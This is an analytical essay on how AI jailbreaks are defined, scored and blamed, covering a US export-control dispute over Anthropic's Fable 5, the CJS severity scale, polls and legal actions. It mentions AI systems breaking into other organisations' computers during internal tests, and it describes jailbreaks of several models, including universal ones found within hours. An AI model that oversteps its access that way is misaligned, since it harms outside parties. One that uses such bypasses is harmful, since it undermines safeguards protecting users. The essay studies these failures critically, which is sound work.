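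Anthropic's side denies that it refused to fix anything. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company told Fox Business that on the first call the company was given no details and was told to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. The two accounts may describe much the same conversation, since an executive who won't pull a product before seeing the evidence could look obstructive to officials who think they already have proof.

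The disagreement matters because Anthropic's argument about halting all releases depends on the premise that any narrow jailbreak disqualifies a model. No developer could meet that standard. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. But CNAS gives a narrower reason for the order: Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". Under such a rule, companies could release imperfect models, provided they withdrew them when the government reported a dangerous bypass. Officials would still have great power over a product with hundreds of millions of users, especially if the company had to act before it could examine the evidence.

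Outsiders could examine very little of the evidence. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. Officials said they had "proof" after consulting the NSA, but the public knows the agency's view only through unnamed sources. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. At least one outside security specialist, Katie Moussouris, has discussed reviewing parts of the report that Amazon gave the government. Anthropic later named the models it had used for comparison, but its announcement did not include enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

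The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which fixing Fable 5 could not do. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, though Sacks denied any connection.

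The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* saw irony in Anthropic's defence, since the company had spent months warning about the dangers of Mythos and now had to argue that existing models could do similar things. The two positions are compatible if the bypass never unlocked the capabilities that make Mythos unusual. But the warnings had given officials good reason to take any hole in Fable 5's safeguards seriously.

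### Responsibility without an accused user

Nobody in this dispute accused a user. Amazon's researchers had done what a usage policy often forbids, but the administration treated them as a credible source. Officials spoke of "vulnerabilities" in Fable 5 that Anthropic had to fix, which is how security specialists talk about a maker's product. They used the word "jailbreak" as evidence against the developer, whereas most of the corporate statements described earlier drew attention to the user by saying that someone had manipulated a system.

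Anthropic accepted the task of prevention but disputed how serious the failure was, and it did not blame Amazon. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. This cooperation does not prove that officials had been right about the danger, because Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. As Fortune (2026) noted, it was preparing to go public, and the threat of another shutdown would have worried investors.

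Some officials thought Anthropic had acted irresponsibly before anyone found a jailbreak. President Trump had signed an executive order that month setting up voluntary government testing of advanced models. According to The Decoder, officials complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the office that could have reviewed it. That office did not yet exist and the testing was voluntary, so the complaint is about Anthropic's judgment and doesn't show that it broke a rule.

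The order also burdened people who had no part in the dispute. Customers lost a tool they relied on. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. A deployer could therefore face new work because someone else had tried to bypass a model's safeguards.

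### Was it a jailbreak, and of what kind?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the restriction within days. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, because the researchers had only asked for ordinary help with code.

Anthropic's own description fell between these and changed slightly, from a potential narrow jailbreak on 12 June to a "minor" one on 30 June. The "minor" category depends on how Anthropic had set up its classifiers. It deliberately makes them block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets something from within that margin, a narrow harmful one gets a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks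 a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

This distinction is sensible, since getting past the safety margin is less serious than reaching what it protects. But Amazon's researchers had obtained code demonstrating an exploit, and Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block, published days after the relaunch announcement, classes exploit development as high-risk. By that list, this part of the finding seems to lie outside the safety margin, even though defenders also write such code to show that a flaw is real and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

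Anthropic has also used "jailbreak" in a stricter sense. When a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and said they showed a bypass of Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. By that definition, a bypass that yields nothing dangerous isn't a jailbreak. Yet the severity scale Anthropic published in July includes a level for such bypasses. A company that switched between the two definitions could report few or many jailbreaks from the same findings.

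"Universal" also has more than one meaning. Anthropic used it for a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, while CNAS uses it for added text, such as DAN, that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. CNAS also reports that AISI, the British institute, developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. That finding came from Anthropic's own model card and does not contradict the company's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But a customer who read only the statement would have had a more favorable impression of the test results.

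The breadth of a jailbreak evidently did not alone determine how governments responded. In April, according to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of testing. GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June. OpenAI may have repaired the weakness, and officials may have feared Fable 5 more because of the abilities its safeguards restricted. The word "narrow" describes how many requests a bypass works on and doesn't indicate how much damage one successful request can do.

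By September, Anthropic had changed the rule under which much of what Amazon found counted as a bypass. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that any user may ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. That permission covers most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June, but not the exploit demonstration. If the capability was harmless, allowing it was the right decision. But a developer that can turn a jailbreak into a permitted use by changing its own rules also has considerable control over how many jailbreaks it has to report.

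### How the CJS scale works

Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the beginning of July, while working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common framework. The levels run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. To choose a level, graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

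- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
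- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

If capability gain is zero, the graders stop and record CJS-0, whatever the other axes would show. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Graders cannot lower it, but they can raise it if the formula understates the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the weakness soon. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, among other examples, that a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and that one that produces a standard exercise from public tutorials is CJS-0.

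Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show why timing matters. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to keep logs, and it let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a line of text. Suppose that in December 2021, before anyone else knew about the flaw, somebody had used a jailbreak to make a model find it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it, so the jailbreak would score high for capability gain. If the technique found nothing except Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, and the total might understate the severity of a flaw in software used all over the world. The graders could then raise the level because of this one result.

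Suppose somebody uses a jailbreak to make a model find Log4Shell today. Security scanners already detect it, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the jailbreak worked on the first try and anyone could copy it from the internet. In 2021, the same output would have given an attacker a vulnerability that defenders didn't know about.

By contrast, the usual scale for software, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), still gives Log4Shell a basic score of 10 out of 10 even though the flaw is now widely known. CVSS grades the flaw in Log4j itself, while CJS grades a way of making a model find it. CVSS also has optional adjustments for current threats and each organisation's circumstances, but people often use the basic score alone.

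CNAS published its own proposal four days before Anthropic announced its framework. It does not combine its four axes into a single number.

| | CJS draft | CNAS proposal | CVSS basic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Bypasses of a model's cyber safeguards | Jailbreaks on any subject | Vulnerabilities in software |
| Danger | Capability gain over existing tools | "Unlocks": how harmful the output is, and whether people could already get it | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
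| Range | Breadth across targets and attacks | "Universality": one prompt, one field or several | Effects on other connected systems |
| Difficulty | Ease of weaponization | "Depth": whether it works in one exchange, a conversation or a long task done by an agent | Complexity of the attack and the access it requires |
| Spread | Discoverability | "Diffusion": how many people can obtain or reproduce it | Not included |
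| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | A judgment that guides the government's response | 0 to 10 |

The rows match only roughly. For example, CJS has no separate axis for CNAS's "depth", which covers what a model can keep doing after it has been jailbroken. Depth is a useful addition because a bypass that keeps working through a long task with real tools can do more harm than one that produces a single bad answer.

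If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak Amazon found gave no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. Officials who believed that it unlocked the full abilities of Mythos would have scored it high on the same axis. The scale alone could not have settled that disagreement, but both sides would have known from it what to test. They could have given the same task to several other models and compared the results. CNAS wants a standing process, run by the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to make this comparison whenever somebody reports a jailbreak. CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the shutdown and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. That is reassuring about the safeguards in general, but the public cannot tell from it whether CAISI confirmed the comparison with other models.

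### What a score of zero can hide

CJS measures how much danger a jailbreak adds, so it does not record whether a safeguard did what its developer promised. For example, a developer might tell schools that its chatbot will not help anyone write malicious software. A pupil then finds a prompt that defeats the safeguard every time, but the chatbot only produces an old program that anyone can download. The correct score would be CJS-0, but the promise would have failed completely, and a school that chose the product because of it would want to know.

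The jailbreak used by the man who read his former partner's email would probably also score zero or close to it on this scale. Instructions for getting into someone's account are easy to find, and the capability axis measures whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as beginners. Yet the chatbot's help was enough for him, and the harm to her was serious. The scale suits a government worried about attacks on banks and power grids, but it isn't designed for harm done by an unskilled person to somebody he knows.

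Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools also makes one developer's score depend on what other developers allow. If a rival releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe, even though no one has fixed them. That rating correctly reflects the added danger. But if every developer relied on it to decide what to fix, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to fix its own, and the overall standard of safeguards would fall.

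*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published in October, measures safeguards in another way. It tests eight open-weight systems in eleven categories of hazard, giving each system the same request with and without a jailbreak attack. The comparison shows how much protection the attack removes, regardless of what attackers could get from other sources. A developer could publish both kinds of result, so that governments could assess the danger and customers could judge whether its safeguards work as promised.

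### Criticism and use

Resilient Cyber describes the four CJS axes as a solid start but criticises the scale for leaving out where a company uses the model. A jailbreak that makes a customer-service chatbot say something embarrassing could shut down a company's live systems if used on a model that controls them. Software security has already had this problem with CVSS severity scores. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using them to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now considers factors such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

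The same article objects to developers owning the scale used to grade their own products. Anthropic's rule that graders can only raise a level offers some protection, but the most important decision comes before that rule applies. If a developer decides that other tools can do the same thing, it scores the capability gain as zero and the grading stops. An independent grader would be most valuable at this step.

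Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to join the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, an existing project of the security group OWASP that covers agents and other AI risks as well as jailbreaks. The article's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success, but its founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA. If each developer and regulator kept a separate scale, a deployer comparing two models would have to convert between scales.

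Anthropic's page still called CJS "an early draft" in late November 2026, and no other developer or government seems to have announced adopting the scale. Anthropic has started using the scale's terms. Its September system card links to the draft and says the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level, so the statement would still be true if testers had found several jailbreaks at the level below.

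## What do people expect safeguards to do?

Few chatbot users will read the system card or learn how graders score a jailbreak. Most rely on a general belief that somebody has made the product reasonably safe. Polls from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what people think safety requires, and whom they would hold responsible if something went wrong.

### Whom people hold responsible

YouGov asked the British public about incidents like the Hugging Face attack, in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during internal tests. 56% said the company that built and deployed the system bears the most responsibility. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had breached. But no outside user had prompted these systems, and "the user" was not among the answers, so the poll can't show how Britons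 would divide responsibility between OpenAI and a user who had jailbroken ChatGPT.

American pollsters have asked about legal liability, often for groups with a position on it. For the campaign group Demand Progress's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults in September 2025 to choose between two statements. Most (59%) preferred the statement that would let people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" from AI hold developers or deployers liable. Another 20% preferred the statement that would have Congress protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon".

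The two statements describe different situations, so they are not opposites. The first is about a faulty product that hurts people through bad advice. The second is about what most people would call misuse, though it doesn't use the word, and it gives a very frightening example. A respondent could reasonably want companies to pay for bad medical advice but not for a weapon whose maker had deceived the chatbot. The only answer the poll offered that person was "unsure", which 21% of respondents chose.

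YouGov also polled 2,000 voting-age Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that wants Congress to protect children from chatbots. *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 90% backed a right for parents to sue an AI company when its products had contributed to a child's suicide, addiction or similar harm. The question assumes that a chatbot is a product and that it contributed to the harm, both of which families have to argue in court.

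Support was lower in a poll about responsibility rather than the right to sue. DOAR (2026), a consultancy that advises trial lawyers, surveyed 1,010 Americans eligible for jury service. Two-thirds thought companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. Younger people and those who knew AI well were less likely to think so.

A poll's headline can also mislead. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports the company's self-funded survey of 1,000 adults, who ranked four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content made with AI. The platform that carried the content came first for 12% of respondents and second for another 32%, who presumably think it has some responsibility.

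In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 52% of the American adults surveyed said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Yet 86% of the same sample wanted the law to make AI developers meet independent safety standards. Many respondents evidently see other people as the greater danger but still expect companies to prevent the harm.

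The word "misuse" can also fit that view. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists "criminal misuse" among the public's main worries and concludes that people want guardrails to keep them safe. The Tech Policy Press commentary *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* criticises companies for blaming irresponsible users, and uses the word to accuse the makers instead, placing the burden on those who create tools "that are so easily misused".

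### What protection they want

Large majorities favour strong protection however pollsters phrase the question. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) and *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) also report on a Reuters/Ipsos survey of Americans from September 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults that summer.

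| Poll | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How important is it that the United States establish guardrails for AI? | 91% very or somewhat important |
| Demand Progress | Should companies have to prove their systems are safe before release? | 76% yes, 12% no |
| Reuters/Ipsos (Lange) | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not |
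| Reuters/Ipsos (International Business Times) | Which matters more, safe development or keeping the US ahead? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |

"Guardrails" is an easy word to agree with because it suggests protection from harm, and the Quinnipiac question doesn't specify what the guardrails would do. The Institute for Family Studies asked respondents to choose between "guardrails to protect children" and preventing state laws that could "burden tech companies", and 90% chose the guardrails. The Demand Progress question sets a stricter standard by requiring proof. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, similarly argues that AI should be "safe before sale".

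Vassilev showed at NIST that nobody can prove a chatbot will refuse every harmful request. Respondents may have been thinking of a standard closer to the one for medicines, which regulators approve after trials even though some patients will have bad reactions. It is also unclear whom respondents would trust to check. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 67% of Americans said they had "not too much" or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

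### What safeguards deliver

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards with access that few outsiders get. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their defences, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was getting harder. Its testers needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

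AISI's 2026 jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 also took hours. These tests covered different subjects and models, so they don't form a trend, but they show that a skilled team can succeed within a working day.

A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to bypass protects against someone who would give up after ten minutes. It is much weaker against a determined group, and once someone has published a method that still works, the next person can bypass it in almost no time.

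Developers have acknowledged that safeguards have limits. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that new filters had cut the success rate of a large set of test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but said the filters might not stop every universal jailbreak. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, would probably never be fully solved.

A safeguard with a low failure rate may still let a persistent user through. Suppose it stops 99 of every 100 attempts. A person who asks one harmful question on impulse will almost certainly get a refusal, but someone who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that monitors accounts may suspend the user first, but the percentage alone doesn't indicate how well the safeguard works against a persistent attacker.

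Safeguards can fail without anyone attacking them. On the day the Raines sued in August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For the parent of a distressed teenager, this weakness matters more than how long experts take to find a jailbreak.

### Is "guardrail" a promise?

Road guardrails are built to meet fairly exact requirements. Engineers test American barriers against particular vehicles, speeds and angles. A common standard requires a barrier to contain a pickup truck weighing about 2.3 tonnes that hits it at 100 kilometres an hour and an angle of 25 degrees. A loaded lorry may go straight through a barrier that meets this standard, and people wouldn't usually consider the barrier defective. Barriers are also meant mainly for drivers who leave the road by mistake.

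The guardrail metaphor therefore suits the curious user who might receive a poisonous home remedy, or the distressed teenager, better than the man who wanted his former partner's email, because he was trying to get through. AI guardrails also usually lack a rating that ordinary customers could understand, although benchmarks like the one from MLCommons are a step towards one. "Safeguard" is vaguer and doesn't suggest a solid barrier, but it can also sound like a guarantee if a company doesn't mention how often its safeguards fail.

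An article about Grok shows how easily people hear "guardrail" as a guarantee. In January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's undressed images, YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons* stated that the tool had "guardrails that prevent it from creating nude or sexually explicit images". The same sentence described users getting pictures of women and children in bikinis and other states of undress. The statement could be literally true if the guardrails covered only nudity, but it would have reassured readers about a system that was failing on an enormous scale. Between 92% and 97% of the Britons polled supported existing guardrails of this kind, including those against instructions for weapons and self-harm. Their support shows what they wanted AI companies to prevent, but not whether they thought the guardrails worked.

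Calling a failure a jailbreak could strengthen or weaken that belief. Prisons usually hold their inmates, so the word may suggest that the safeguard is sound and that only an exceptional effort defeated it. A customer might then wrongly conclude that people who don't attempt jailbreaks have nothing to worry about. Most of the misuse Marchal and colleagues recorded involved no bypass, and OpenAI has said that long, ordinary conversations can weaken its safeguards.

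On the other hand, the word "jailbreak" is itself a warning, because anyone who has heard of ChatGPT jailbreaks knows that people can get past its restrictions. The word "guardrail" doesn't convey this. "Our model resists most jailbreaks" is more candid than "our model has robust guardrails", because "most" implies that some attempts succeed.

The poll results above don't show which effect is stronger, because they measure the protection people want and not how well they think it works. Research on cars provides some evidence that a name can raise expectations. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they thought was safe to do while using driver-assistance systems, identified only by name. For "Autopilot", Tesla's name, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with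 a third or fewer for each of the other names. All the systems required the driver to stay attentive.

The comparison with "Autopilot" gives more reason for concern about "guardrail" than about "jailbreak", because "Autopilot" names a product and "jailbreak" names an event. Researchers could test the effect of wording by telling some people that users had jailbroken a chatbot and others that its safeguards had failed, then asking both groups to estimate how many of 100 harmful requests it would answer.

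### When an assurance becomes a legal problem

A company can break the law by leading customers to expect more than they get. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its longstanding policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. If reasonable customers take "guardrails that prevent" something to mean that it won't happen, a company that uses the phrase may be held to that meaning.

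The FTC is investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's report, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), says that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to compel senior executives to answer questions.

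The request for marketing materials matters because an investigator with both the advertisements and the safeguard records can compare what a company told customers with what it knew. But issuing a subpoena does not amount to an accusation, and the FTC has not publicly alleged that either company deceived anyone.

In a complaint filed on 16 November, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public" that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and secure test environments. The state calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

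The alleged deception concerns how OpenAI contained models during testing, not how well ChatGPT refuses customers' requests, so a court could decide the claim without considering jailbreaks. Even so, blaming a user does little to answer an accusation of deception, because California's unfair competition law requires the state to show only that the public was likely to be deceived. Under that law, a court can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation.

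OpenAI could argue that "appropriate safeguards" is too general to count as a factual promise, and that it had openly warned of the dangers. The complaint treats those warnings as evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger, and says the company had been describing the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A warning that a technology is dangerous doesn't necessarily correct an assurance that the company has it under control, and people who hear both may take the warning as a sign of care.

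The suit's other claim is public nuisance, which gave Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) its headline. This claim does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers the community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. According to Wells, Attorney General Bonta described the law as simple: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." That is much closer to what people told the pollsters they wanted, though his summary does not define a proper safeguard.

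### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they can be liable for misstatements. *Whose Risks Count?*, a November study by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), used these filings to check whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

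The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI risk into the same 24 types, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had mentioned that type of risk at either time.

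In 950 cases, or half, the company had not disclosed the risk type either before or after the incident. In 845 it had disclosed it both before and after, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The undisclosed share has fallen quickly, however, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

The study groups fraud, scams and manipulation together, and 42% of these incidents fell under a risk type that the company never disclosed. In most of them, a user or another outsider had misused the system, for instance to run scam advertisements with faked videos on Facebook. The share for all incidents was higher, at 50%, but Allmendinger and colleagues single out the 42% because they expected fraud to threaten the companies' own finances and so to appear in filings more reliably.

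Their explanation begins with the legal test, which requires a company to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Harm to other people therefore counts only if it is likely to harm the company too. When a fraudster uses an AI system, the victims lose the money and the company rarely has to repay them, partly because Section 230 largely shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. Companies also seem to start disclosing fraud only after they come under pressure. When a company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk before a fraud incident, it did so afterwards in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for incidents of all types.

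The developer's accounts would also not show the loss to the woman whose former partner read her email with a chatbot's help, unless she sued successfully or a regulator fined the company. If courts begin to hold developers liable for what their chatbots write, more of these harms should appear in company filings.

The study follows the EU AI Act, under which a person using AI privately is not a deployer, so it links each incident to the company even if a user caused the harm deliberately. One database had listed the hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers alongside Meta, but the researchers did not adopt such labels. This choice makes sense in a study of corporate disclosure, though it means the totals do not measure corporate fault.

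Matching by risk type is also a lenient test, because a company could pass with a general sentence about its AI, such as the warning in Meta's January 2026 annual report about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". A stricter test would have found more undisclosed incidents. The databases depend on press coverage and over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. The sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The researchers could not see what incidents cost companies, so they cannot tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or the company failed to report a cost it should have.
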